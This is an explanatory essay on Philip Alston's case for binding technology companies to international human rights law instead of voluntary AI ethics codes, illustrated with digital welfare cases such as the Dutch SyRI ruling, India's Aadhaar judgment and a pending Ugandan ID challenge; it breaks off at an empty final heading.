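# Philip Alston's case for governing technology by human rights law instead of AI ethics

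## Philip Alston, human rights law and ethics codes

Philip Alston is an Australian-born international lawyer and a professor at New York University School of Law. From 2014 to 2020 he served as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert who reports on how governments treat people living in poverty. Partway through that term he began writing about the computer systems that governments use to run welfare, and then about the companies that build them. Those companies were then publishing ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which Alston thought protected nobody. He argued that governments should instead hold technology companies to international human rights law, which most states had accepted decades earlier.

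### Alston and his UN mandates

Alston has spent most of his career in universities. *Philip Alston*, a biography from his own research centre, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, lists posts at Harvard, the Australian National University and the European University Institute in Florence, and a period as chief of staff to an Australian cabinet minister in the 1970s. He also chaired the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights from 1991 to 1998, according to *Philip Alston*, a profile from Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee is a panel of experts that oversees one of the two main human rights treaties.

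Alston's first term as a Special Rapporteur, from 2004 to 2010, concerned extrajudicial executions, which are killings outside any lawful judicial process. He led missions to Sri Lanka, Nigeria, the Philippines, Afghanistan and the United States, among other countries. The work also brought him to AI earlier than most human rights lawyers. In *Appeal for Human Rights*, an account of Alston's 2019 lecture in Zurich, Huber reports that Alston advised the UN in 2010 to look harder at the law on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves.

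In NYU Law's *A Voice for the Poor*, Alston explained that unlawful killings are "at one level" easier to investigate than poverty, because an investigator can count bodies and identify victims and perpetrators. Poverty has many causes, and a government can blame it on things outside its control.

Rapporteurs have limited powers and cannot order a government to do anything. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints them. Under the United Nations' *Manual of Operations of the Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2008), a rapporteur serves at most six years, receives expenses but no salary, and may examine any country on the subject of the mandate, even one that has not ratified the relevant treaties. Nolan, Leibl and colleagues (2025) describe what rapporteurs can do in *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures*. A rapporteur can write to a government,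 and sometimes to a company, to set out an alleged violation and ask for an explanation. The UN publishes the letter and any reply. Rapporteurs can also make official visits, usually no more than three a year, but only if the government invites them. Each reports annually to the Council, and most also report to the General Assembly.

That leaves publicity, which sometimes works. In 2014 Alston and two other rapporteurs condemned the city of Detroit for cutting off water to residents who could not pay their bills, and within days the authorities promised to revise policies they had called non-negotiable. This account comes from Alston's own law school, and it doesn't establish how much the statement contributed. Alston himself said in NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia*, a report of a public discussion in October 2019, that human rights advocates had long assumed governments would fall into line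 if someone told the truth loudly enough, but that this "actually has very limited traction". He therefore wrote bluntly and included lines for reporters to quote, and his work should be read with that in mind.

### From poverty to the digital welfare state

During his term, Alston made 11 official country visits and wrote 12 thematic reports, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *UN Special Rapporteur on Extreme Poverty and Human Rights*. He said the thematic reports could cover almost any subject because people in poverty feel nearly every human rights violation more strongly. His work on technology began with one of the country visits.

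In December 2017 Alston spent two weeks in the United States. His statement at the end of the trip, which the online magazine Jadaliyya republished as *Statement on Visit to the USA by United Nations Special Rapporteur* (2017), describes how Los Angeles matched homeless people to housing. A caseworker or volunteer asked each person a long list of questions. One algorithm turned the answers into a vulnerability score between 1 and 17, and another matched the most vulnerable people to suitable housing. Alston granted that officials meant well and that the previous system had, by most accounts, been dysfunctional. But the questions covered sex work, stolen medication and contact with the police, and federal standards allowed homelessness agencies to share such data with police officers who asked for it orally, without a warrant. Los Angeles officials assured him that the police had no access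 to the data, which the police told him was "unfortunate". Many people who answered the questions would never get permanent housing, because the city had too little of it.

Alston raised a related worry about the software that American judges were starting to consult when deciding whom to release before trial. These tools compare a defendant with other people who share certain characteristics and return a risk of "high", "moderate" or "low". Critics told him that setting the threshold for "high" is a political choice, yet private developers often made it and could keep the tools' workings secret as commercial property. He repeated these concerns in the official United Nations report on the visit, from May 2018, while welcoming the move away from cash bail. He focused on such systems because he thought the poor were often "a testing ground" for practices that governments later apply to everyone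 else.

Christiaan van Veen, Alston's adviser, remembered blank reactions when the two of them visited Britain in November 2018 and asked about software in the benefits system. People were puzzled that a UN poverty expert would care about it. In *Why the Digitization of Welfare States is a Pressing Human Rights Issue*, van Veen (2019) observed that the human rights movement had paid the subject relatively little attention.

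Alston made his fullest case in a report to the UN General Assembly in October 2019, after asking for evidence and receiving some 60 submissions, 22 of them from governments. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019) called its subject the "digital welfare state", meaning social protection that governments run through digital data and automated systems, which they use to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". One of his examples came from Australia, where the government matched data from different sources by computer to find people it had apparently overpaid, then sent out vast numbers of debt notices based on the matches. A very high proportion of the notices were wrong. Alston listed the scheme, which Australians called "robo-debt", among the welfare programmes whose designers had given too little attention to whether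 they were legal.

### How international human rights law works

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules, and their interpretation by courts and expert bodies, that bind states to respect and protect listed rights. (Customary rules are ones that states generally follow and accept as law without having signed anything.) The list goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is not itself a treaty. Two treaties of 1966 turned most of its contents into legal obligations:

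- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects, among other things, privacy, fair trial, free expression and peaceful assembly.
- The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects social security, health, education and an adequate standard of living. It allows states to realise these rights progressively, as their resources permit.

A covenant binds the states that ratify it. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Alston therefore concentrated on civil and political rights in his 2017 statement, but he insisted that "denial does not eliminate responsibility".

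The texts are short and general, so much depends on who interprets them. Each covenant has its own committee of independent experts, which examines reports from states and publishes guidance on what a right involves. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the civil and political covenant, is separate from the Human Rights Council, the body of governments that appoints rapporteurs. The other covenant's committee, which Alston once chaired, advised in 2007 that the right to social security includes access to benefits without discrimination. That guidance raises the question of whether a government may offer benefits only to people who can use a website. National and regional courts also interpret the rights, case by case.

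Few of these rights are absolute. Chatham House, a London policy institute that favours a larger place for human rights in AI governance, describes how the Human Rights Committee assesses a restriction on peaceful assembly. The committee first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference had a basis in law and was necessary for, and proportionate to, an aim that the covenant permits, such as public safety. To be proportionate, an interference must go no further than its aim justifies. Much the same reasoning applies to a welfare database. Collecting people's records interferes with their privacy, and catching fraud is a legitimate aim, so the dispute tends to be about whether a statute authorised the collection and whether the state could have managed with less data.

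A person who believes that the state has violated her rights starts in her own country's courts. In many countries, especially in Europe, human rights treaties have constitutional or near-constitutional standing, and judges can issue rulings that bind the government. If the national courts fail her, she may be able to turn to a regional court. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against member states of the Council of Europe under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Americas and Africa have their own courts, which are harder for individuals to reach, and Asia has no equivalent. The UN committees can also consider individual complaints against states that have agreed to the procedure, but their conclusions lack the force of a court judgment.

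### What the law asks of companies

The defendant in each of these proceedings is a state, because the covenants do not bind companies. If a contractor's software wrongly stops someone's benefit, she can bring a human rights claim against the government that used the software, but any claim against the contractor has to rest on ordinary national law, such as data protection or consumer law. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by private companies, but if a state neglects this duty, the company has no human rights obligation that a court can enforce.

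The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, partly close the gap. They restate governments' duty to take reasonable steps to make companies respect human rights. They also set out a responsibility for companies, which covers everyone their operations affect, in any country. To meet it, a company should practise due diligence by finding out in advance how its products might harm people's rights and acting on what it finds. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, since the Principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them breaks no international law and faces no penalty under them. Chatham House concedes that companies understand their responsibilities only "patchily", but sees national laws and investors slowly pushing them to take human rights into account.

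This distinction helps explain Alston's remark in the Zurich lecture, as reported by Huber, that companies that gather vast amounts of personal data for commercial use contravene the right to privacy. The remark would be wrong as a claim about treaty law, but it makes sense if Alston meant that such companies fall short of a standard they ought to meet, which is how the Guiding Principles treat the matter.

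### The ethics codes

An ethics code is a set of principles for developing or using technology that an organisation adopts voluntarily and no court enforces. Many codes for AI appeared between about 2016 and 2019, and Alston listed seven examples in a footnote to his 2019 report. Three came from companies: IBM's *Everyday ethics for artificial intelligence* (2018), Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) and Google's AI principles. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, issued ethical principles for AI and data analytics in 2017. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, ran a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Asilomar AI principles in 2017. An expert group set up by the European Commission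 published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019.

That group is more varied than one might expect from Alston's complaint, which was mainly about the technology industry. But he said the industry was "producing, influencing and embracing" codes, and it could influence or embrace codes that others wrote.

Alston acknowledged that most AI ethics codes refer to human rights, and the IEEE's model process for designing systems makes protecting them its first ethical principle. But even a prominent reference does not give anyone a right to sue, and according to Chatham House, only around 15 per cent of the sets of principles that mention human rights use them as their framework.

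According to Huber, people who write ethics codes say they prefer them to law because law is too inflexible for the new situations AI creates, whereas guidelines can adapt. Chatham House partly agrees and thinks ethics can usefully precede and supplement regulation. Critics suspect the code writers of ethics-washing, which means using ethics codes, boards or research to look responsible and ward off binding regulation.

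Alston's demand is narrower than his rhetoric sometimes suggests. He asks governments to use regulation to ensure that technology companies are "legally required to respect applicable international human rights standards". This obligation would come from laws that governments have yet to pass, and he does not say that human rights treaties already bind the companies.

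## Alston's argument in Britain, Zurich and New York, 2018 to 2019

When Alston took up AI ethics in November 2018, he was writing about the British government, and he proposed stronger data protection law as the remedy. Over the next eleven months he began criticizing the technology industry, in a lecture in Zurich, a report to the UN General Assembly and the speech in which he presented that report.

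### Britain, November 2018

Alston toured Britain from 5 to 16 November 2018 and published his findings on the last day. *Statement on Visit to the United Kingdom* (Alston, 2018) is mostly about austerity, but several pages deal with Universal Credit, a monthly payment that was replacing six older benefits. The government expected people to claim it online, but only 54 per cent of claimants managed to do so without help, according to the welfare ministry's own survey.

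Behind the website, a computer calculated payments from earnings data that employers sent to the tax authority. The ministry told Alston that 2 per cent of the millions of monthly transactions were incorrect and that 50 civil servants dealt with the errors full-time. He complained that officials trusted the computer by default, so a claimant could wait weeks for the right amount even with a pay slip that proved the mistake.

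Local authorities were using software, mostly from private vendors, that rated claimants as a low, medium or high risk of fraud and error. Investigators looked more closely at claimants rated high risk, who often didn't know about the rating. When campaigners and journalists asked how such systems worked, departments typically replied that an answer would harm commercial interests, breach intellectual property or help people to "game the system". Alston thought this secrecy made the right to contest a decision "illusory". He thought governments use technology to carry out their political preferences, and he didn't blame the technology itself.

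The government was also setting up an AI Council, an Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Alston welcomed them but thought they relied too heavily on ethics. He wrote that concepts such as fairness "are without agreed upon definitions, unlike human rights which are ...". Because automation can severely restrict people's rights, he wanted the rule of law, "not just an ethical code", to govern it.

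Alston claimed both that human rights are better defined than ethical concepts and that they are binding. These are separate claims, because a precise rule may not be binding. A company could publish a code promising never to sell face recognition to the police, and drop it a year later. A binding law can also be vague. The covenant on civil and political rights guarantees a fair trial, and lawyers have argued ever since about what is fair. A defendant who thinks her trial was unfair has no agreed definition to rely on, but a higher court may have to rule on her complaint.

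In 2018 Alston proposed a modest remedy, a stronger legal framework enforced by regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection. He saw promise in the European Union's rules on automated decisions, but worried that Britain's Data Protection Act of 2018 left a loophole for data sharing within government. He was not the first to find ethics too weak. According to Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, the digital rights group and others had already called for enforceable instruments in 2018, when they launched the Toronto Declaration on equality and machine learning.

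Alston cut the ethics passage from the digital section of his final report, *Visit to the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Alston, 2019), published in April. He shortened the section to eight paragraphs but kept the payment errors and the risk scores. None of his 11 recommendations to the British government dealt with automation, and ministers had little reason to discuss it because they replied largely recommendation by recommendation. In the UK Government's *Comments by the State* (2019), they regretted his "inflammatory language and overtly political tone" and said that people who could not suitably claim online had alternatives. They ignored the risk scores, and because Alston had cut the ethics passage, they did not have to defend their new ethics bodies.

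### Zurich, 2019

Huber, who covered the Zurich lecture for the university, quoted Alston directly only three times. She paraphrased the rest, including the most sweeping claims, so the wording of those claims is hers.

One of these is that ethical principles "are not normative" and rest on different philosophical theories that people could discuss endlessly. The claim that they are not normative can't be right as stated, since any principle about what people ought to do is normative. Alston presumably meant that they are not legally binding. The claim about philosophical theories is a stronger version of the point about definitions made in Britain.

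Huber also reports Alston's observation that the experts who write ethical standards frequently represent the technology industry. Saslow and Lorenz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, made much the same complaint that September, and added that American or Chinese companies often dominate the debate. Authorship is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't a sufficient argument, since governments wrote the human rights treaties that bind them. The relevant difference is that a company can usually amend its own code whenever it likes and interpret it itself, whereas a state that has ratified a covenant cannot rewrite it alone, and independent experts and judges decide what the covenant requires.

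Huber quotes Alston as saying that human rights offer "very significant legitimacy", above all to people who work on AI. Apart from any question of enforcement, an engineer who objects to a product on human rights grounds can appeal to something that governments of very different kinds have accepted, instead of her own opinion or her employer's. But acceptance is uneven, which is a problem for Alston's subject. The United States, home of most of the companies he criticised, has never ratified the covenant that protects social security.

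Finally, Huber reports that people in almost all countries can take legal action over breaches of human rights. The same can't be said of ethics codes, so the case for human rights law depends heavily on whether this claim is true.

### New York, October 2019

Alston's report to the General Assembly, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), is dated 11 October 2019. Less than three weeks earlier, Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had warned the same Assembly about round-the-clock surveillance and about algorithms that leave people unable to plead extenuating circumstances. Johnson said that the Universal Declaration would mean nothing unless new technology reflected the rights in it. Alston agreed with the warning and said it fitted Universal Credit rather well. But he said that governments had never regulated the technology industry as if human rights were at stake,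 and that the big companies and their political supporters had worked hard to keep it that way. He summarized their outlook in four propositions and answered each.

In Alston's account, they hold that innovation needs freedom, above all from regulation. His example is the early call by Facebook's founder to "move fast and break things". Alston replied that this ends with a handful of executives replacing legislatures in deciding where society should go, and that extreme inequality had grown alongside it. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that regulation slows innovation, because his reply is about who should decide. Others at the UN share his worry about concentrated power. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council that a few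 men had almost unlimited control of AI.

The companies also hold that there are no universal values. Alston quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who had asked in a book how the world could agree on ethics for computers when it cannot agree on philosophical issues for people. Alston called such arguments "self-serving and ill-informed". Governments everywhere have accepted human rights standards, many of them binding, and courts and expert bodies have spent more than half a century working out what they mean. He accepted that there was plenty of room for philosophical disagreement, but not about core values. This is the best of his four answers because it doesn't require agreement about philosophy, since governments with incompatible reasons for prohibiting discrimination can still sign the same treaty.

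His third target was the belief that governments are slow and clumsy and always respond to yesterday's problem. His example was Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican leader in the US House of Representatives. Alston pointed out that banks, airlines, arms makers and drug companies could make the same argument, yet governments had let only the technology industry regulate itself to such an extreme degree. He added that no empirical evidence shows that innovation and regulation are fundamentally incompatible. This puts the burden of proof on the industry, where it arguably belongs, but doesn't show that legislators can keep up.

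Alston disputed that the free market is the best regulator, arguing that the big companies are deeply anti-competitive and so face little market pressure. He also cited the "great scandals of recent years" as proof that the public must be able to hold these companies to account.

The four propositions are a composite, which Alston offered as a summary "for present purposes". A rhetorical question from one executive and an article by one congressman are weak evidence of what an industry thinks. Some companies would reject the description. At a discussion covered in Digital Watch's *New Technologies and the Impact on Human Rights*, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change spoke of a "human rights free zone for business". Google's Alexandra Walden described her company's commitment to human rights through the UN Guiding Principles and favoured proportionate, risk-based regulation. Alston could reply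 that the Principles carry no penalties.

Alston then wrote that most ethics codes mention human rights, but that "the substance of human rights law is invariably lacking" and the mention serves only to make the code look legitimate and universal. He argued that the ethical ideas in the codes are open-ended, need not rest on any legal or philosophical argument, and can take whatever shape suits the industry. He added that the codes have no mechanism for holding anyone to account and are often incoherent, and that their writers rarely consult the people affected or admit that one principle may conflict with another. This is the fullest version of his case against ethics, but it is mostly assertion. Alston cited a chapter by Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna for the list of faults, but he did not show which faults any of his seven example codes had.

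Alston also criticized his fellow human rights advocates, saying they had done "a very poor job" of persuading industry, governments or the public that any of this mattered.

A week later he presented the report to the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights. In his speech, *Statement by Philip Alston* (2019), he said that private companies sell governments the idea of a digital welfare system, design the software, run the programmes and hand out the benefits, yet, at their own insistence, are not governed by human rights standards. He said that "weak codes of ethics" that mention human rights in passing and depend on the preferences of the big companies "offer no protection for the rights and interests of individuals". The day before, he had co-hosted a discussion with Amnesty International and his research centre. The text about it in CHRGJ's *Human Rights in the Digital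 Age* similarly describes many initiatives as "entirely voluntary" and "based in malleable conceptions of ethics".

"No protection" is too strong if he meant every ethics code, because employees or journalists can sometimes embarrass a company into keeping a promise. The claim is easier to defend if it is about what a benefit claimant can insist on. If software wrongly cuts off her money, a vendor's published commitment to fairness gives her no one to appeal to and no right to an answer.

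### What Alston wanted governments to do

By October 2019 Alston had extended his remedy well beyond data protection. He gave examples of how far companies had moved into public welfare. A subsidiary of the firm Net1 had distributed South Africa's social grants, Visa and a company called Indue took part in Australian trials of a cashless welfare card, and IBM worked on a system for managing social assistance in Ontario. Confidentiality clauses, intellectual property and gaps in freedom of information laws often prevented the public from finding out what such companies did. He concluded that the "starting point" was for governments to require technology companies by law to respect human rights standards.

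Alston said little about how human rights law would apply to companies. Its standards were written for states, and many do not transfer easily. A state must provide social security as far as its resources allow, but it is not obvious what a company that supplies the database must do under the same right. A legislature would have to decide which duties apply to which companies, who enforces them, and whether a claimant can sue the company or only complain to a regulator. Leaving these questions open is normal for a UN report, but it makes his proposal less definite than the law he contrasts with ethics.

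Alston does not appear to have publicly repeated or revised his argument against ethics codes between 2021 and 2026. He is still interested in new technologies, which the 2024 edition of his textbook covers, according to CHRGJ's *New Casebook—International Human Rights by P. Alston* (2024).

Other UN bodies have taken up parts of the demand. In June 2025 the Working Group on Business and Human Rights told the Human Rights Council that states and businesses must follow human rights standards when they buy and use AI, but it wanted regulation to build on the Guiding Principles, according to JURIST's *UN says use of artificial intelligence must comply with international human rights* (2025). On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted, without a vote, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. According to the legal scholar Yuval Shany's summary in the Institute for Ethics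 in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the resolution reaffirms that international law applies to AI and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

### Fraud detection and the problem of conflicting rights

Before Alston presented his report, the philosopher Cansu Canca, founder of the AI Ethics Lab, had raised a serious objection to his claim that human rights are more definite than ethics. She was answering a Harvard Law School report and did not mention him, but her argument applies. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, granted that nearly everyone accepts the Universal Declaration. She pointed out that nearly everyone also agrees about ethics at that level of generality, accepting that happiness, health, justice and self-government are good. The hard questions arise when accepted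 values conflict, and the Declaration contains no guidance on what to do then.

Canca's example was software that helps doctors diagnose disease. It serves the right to life, but developers need patients' data to build it, which threatens privacy. If engineers can protect both, any ethical theory would approve, and so would a human rights lawyer. If they can't, Canca thought the Declaration led to a "dead end", while moral philosophy could still help. A utilitarian would seek the least overall harm. A Kantian would ask what privacy requires when only sophisticated methods could trace anonymous data back to a patient, and a theorist of social justice would look at which groups gain and lose.

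Welfare fraud is a harder test for Alston because it is his own subject. A ministry might want software that compares claimants' records across several databases and selects people to investigate. Alston warned that claimants may have to give up their privacy to receive social security. The Declaration protects both rights but gives no rule for choosing between them.

A human rights lawyer would reply that nobody has to stop at the Declaration. She has treaties, past judgments and the test of proportionality, and would take the ministry through a series of questions:

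1. Has a statute authorised the ministry to combine these records? Many governments fail here. In his October speech Alston compared those rushing to build biometric identity systems to the Queen in *Alice in Wonderland*: "digital system first, law later".
2. Is the aim legitimate? Catching fraud plainly is.
3. Does the software actually catch fraud? One submission to Alston explained that apparent fraud often comes from confusion, complicated rules and errors that people cannot correct. If so, a mismatch between two databases is weak evidence of dishonesty.
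4. Could the ministry manage with less? It might check a random sample, use fewer databases, or ask a claimant to explain a discrepancy before searching further.
5. Is the gain worth the intrusion on everyone whose records the ministry searches, most of whom have done nothing wrong?

This answers Canca well for the first four questions. A court can rule against a ministry that has no statute, or whose software mostly finds clerical errors, without deciding how much privacy is worth. Her objection still applies to the fifth question, because no treaty sets the relative weight of privacy and public money, and judges who follow the same steps can weigh the two differently. India's Supreme Court, for instance, considered registering biometric data for welfare a minimal intrusion on privacy.

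Canca would probably say, with some justification, that a judge at this point is doing ethics. But the judge must also decide, give reasons and bind the government, which no philosopher can do. That is a better argument for human rights law than the one about definitions. It also suits Alston's purpose, since Canca was defending ethical reasoning and he was attacking ethics codes, which often contain very little of it. Both also complained about how conflicts were handled. He criticised the codes because their writers seldom acknowledge conflicts between principles, and she criticised the Harvard report for pointing out conflicts between rights without resolving them.

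The law may be less settled than Alston implied where AI raises new questions. In late 2025 Shany published a white paper on an "International AI Bill of Human Rights". It includes proposals for adapting existing standards, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Human Rights Summit*. Lawyers have extended existing rights to new technology before and can do so again, but until a court or treaty body rules, they are arguing about what those rights ought to mean.

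### Who can go to court

A binding decision is an advantage only if someone can obtain one. Huber's paraphrase, that people can take legal action in almost all countries, may be true in the limited sense that almost every country has courts and laws protecting some rights, but it doesn't follow that a person on benefits can challenge an algorithm.

Alston's own findings in Britain are the best evidence against the broader reading. The government had sharply cut legal aid in England and Wales since 2012, and Alston wrote in 2018 that many poor and disabled people could no longer afford to challenge a refusal or reduction of benefits and were "effectively deprived of their human right to a remedy". Secrecy makes this worse, because claimants who don't know that software has rated them high-risk have no reason to call a lawyer.

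Legal aid would not solve everything. Alston admired Scotland's new social security system, which was built on the principle that social security is a human right. But he noted in his April 2019 report that the Scottish statute offers no redress to someone whose right to social security is violated. He ended the report by urging Britain to recognise social rights in legislation, which suggests that people could not already enforce them there.

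## Human rights law in court: the Dutch, Indian and Ugandan cases

The Dutch case is the best evidence for Alston's claim that human rights law binds governments. In February 2020 a court in The Hague disapplied the legislation behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation violated the right to private life. India's Supreme Court had used much the same reasoning in 2018 to uphold most of a far larger identity system. A Ugandan case, in which Alston also took part, has gone more than four years without a known judgment.

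### What SyRI did

SyRI let Dutch authorities combine their records and search them for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the procedure:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project.
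2. They supplied their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits.
3. A private foundation replaced the names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. Each indicator of fraud carried points, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above a set threshold produced a "potential hit".
4. The foundation restored the names behind the hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who looked for mistakes and decided which people deserved investigation.
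5. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the bodies taking part. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police could ask for it.

Nobody had to tell a person that there was a report on her, although she could ask whether the register contained one. The government kept the indicators and the model secret. In an earlier project, officials in 65 municipalities used water consumption to check whether claimants who said they lived alone really did.

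Van Veen attended the hearing in October 2019 and described it in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). When the judges asked why the indicators had to be secret, the State's lawyer replied that claimants who knew water use was an indicator might leave their taps running. The judges also asked why SyRI searched poor neighbourhoods and not, say, Bloemendaal, one of the country's richest municipalities. The lawyer admitted that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in the chosen areas, but the State considered it reason enough that more people there received benefits.

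### The claimants and Alston's brief

A coalition of civil society groups led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued the State in March 2018, and the country's main trade union federation joined them. Dutch law allows such groups to sue on behalf of the people they represent. This was important because most individual claims would have failed, since SyRI's secrecy left people with no way of knowing that the system had flagged them. The court declared the claims of the two individuals in the coalition inadmissible and decided the case for the organisations.

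Alston learned of the case at a strategy meeting in February 2019, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. Later that year he sent the court an amicus brief, a legal opinion from someone who is not a party to the case. In a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), he wrote that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". He also argued that it appeared to discriminate against people who were poor or from a minority background, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

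Political pressure had some effect before the court ruled. After residents and the union campaigned against SyRI in Rotterdam, the mayor stopped using it there in July 2019.

### How the court reasoned

Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must disapply one that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. The claimants therefore needed international law, unlike claimants in many other countries. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under the usual test, interference with this right must have a legal basis, be proportionate and serve a legitimate aim, which can include the country's economic well-being.

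The court first considered how serious the interference was. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, while the claimants called it data mining and profiling. The judges could not tell who was right, because the State would not disclose the model. They accepted that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed for it. They also found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed.

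Fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The State put social security fraud at €153 million, which the claimants did not contest, and the court agreed that there was a pressing need to act. The claimants replied that SyRI did not work. Privacy First, one of the claimants, cites a June 2019 newspaper report that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster. The court held that the State did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness beforehand. That is surprisingly lenient, because it is hard to justify an intrusion by its benefits if nobody has shown that it has any.

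SyRI failed on proportionality, for three main reasons:

- The legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It gave no information about how the model worked or how officials had validated it, so a person could hardly defend herself against a risk report. Nor could anyone check whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background.
- The list of permitted data was so long that the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".
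- No independent body reviewed a project before it started. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The third reason comes closest to Alston's complaint about ethics codes. The Dutch agencies had to follow rules on necessity and explain in writing how they met them, but they judged their own compliance. The court was willing to give the legislature some latitude but still found this self-assessment inadequate.

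### What the court left open, and what followed

The court did not decide whether SyRI discriminated against anyone. It mentioned Alston's support for the claimants on this point and agreed that there was a risk of discrimination, but said only that nobody could verify whether the safeguards were sufficient. It added that using SyRI only in "problem" districts was not necessarily disproportionate. It also did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper basis in law, whether SyRI broke the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, or whether it violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

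Alston called the result "a clear victory", and the UN press release, republished by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), said that the court had ordered an immediate halt. The formal ruling was narrower, declaring that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the claimant organisations and the people they represented. The court refused to order the State to disclose its risk models or destroy the data. It also left in force Section 64 of the same act, which allows agencies to share data to fight fraud without SyRI. It suggested that other safeguards might compensate for a secret model, so a government could try again with a better-designed law.

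The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But in 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the authorities had kept using an adapted version of the method in poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 the Dutch Senate passed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The Act took effect in 2025 and allows several standing partnerships of public bodies, some of which also work with private companies, to pool personal data, mainly to fight financial and organised crime. Unlike the SyRI legislation, it provides for committees that advise on whether the processing is lawful. The judgment seems to have changed the conditions under which the Dutch state may link data more than it reduced the amount of linking.

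### India's Aadhaar judgment

Aadhaar gives residents of India a 12-digit number tied to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. More than a billion people had one by 2018. A 2016 law allowed the government to demand the number from anyone claiming a subsidy or benefit. Opponents argued that this violated the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised as a constitutional right in 2017.

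In September 2018 the court upheld the core of the system by four votes to one. The majority asked nearly the same questions as the Dutch judges, although it was applying India's constitution. It thought the state collected very little data. It reasoned that Aadhaar helped food and money reach the people entitled to them, and so served the right of the poor to live with dignity. The majority was therefore weighing the same people's right to privacy against their right to welfare, and the right to welfare counted in the government's favour.

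Many labourers and old people have worn fingerprints that scanners sometimes reject. The majority of the judges relied on the identity authority's claim that its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate, and said that scrapping Aadhaar would hurt the 99.76 per cent for the sake of the few who were excluded. They also accepted official assurances that people whose scans failed could prove their identity in other ways. Justice Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole programme. He thought the state had not shown that less intrusive means would fail, and that a person's access to food should not depend on a machine's error rate.

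The majority struck down the provision that let private companies demand Aadhaar under a contract, and the rules that forced people to link it to bank accounts and mobile phones. In 2019 parliament amended the law so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar again if customers volunteered.

### The Ugandan case

Uganda's government introduced a national digital identity card in 2014, and people need it to get health care and social security. Three Ugandan organisations went to the High Court on 25 April 2022, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. They argued that the card requirement shut older people out of a cash grant and women out of health centres. They wanted the court to declare that this exclusion violated human rights, supervise the system and make the authorities accept other forms of identification, according to OpenGlobalRights'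 *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*.

The article also says that judges in India, Kenya and Jamaica had restricted or struck down identity systems, but none had invalidated one because it excluded people. The Ugandan claimants rely mainly on the rights to health, social security and equality, so they are asking for something no court had yet granted. According to the Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs*, the government answers that there is no evidence of exclusion and that cash programmes need reliable identification.

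After his term as rapporteur ended, Alston applied as a professor to submit a brief. The government objected, but a judge admitted him on 24 March 2023. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Prominent human rights expert admitted as amicus curiae in groundbreaking legal challenge* (2023), he set out Uganda's obligations under international law in a 32-page brief and argued that a government must meet a high burden of proof to justify any measure that leads to exclusion.

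The parties were due back in court that April, but no judgment appears to have followed. The lead claimant, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER), mentioned none in its statement of 16 September 2026, *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System*. The card was still mandatory for vital public services, and 10 million people were still unregistered. Correcting some errors on a card cost up to 200,000 shillings, nearly two months' income for someone at the national poverty line. ISER urged the government to accept alternative identification, repeating what it had asked the court to order four years earlier.

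### Why the results differed

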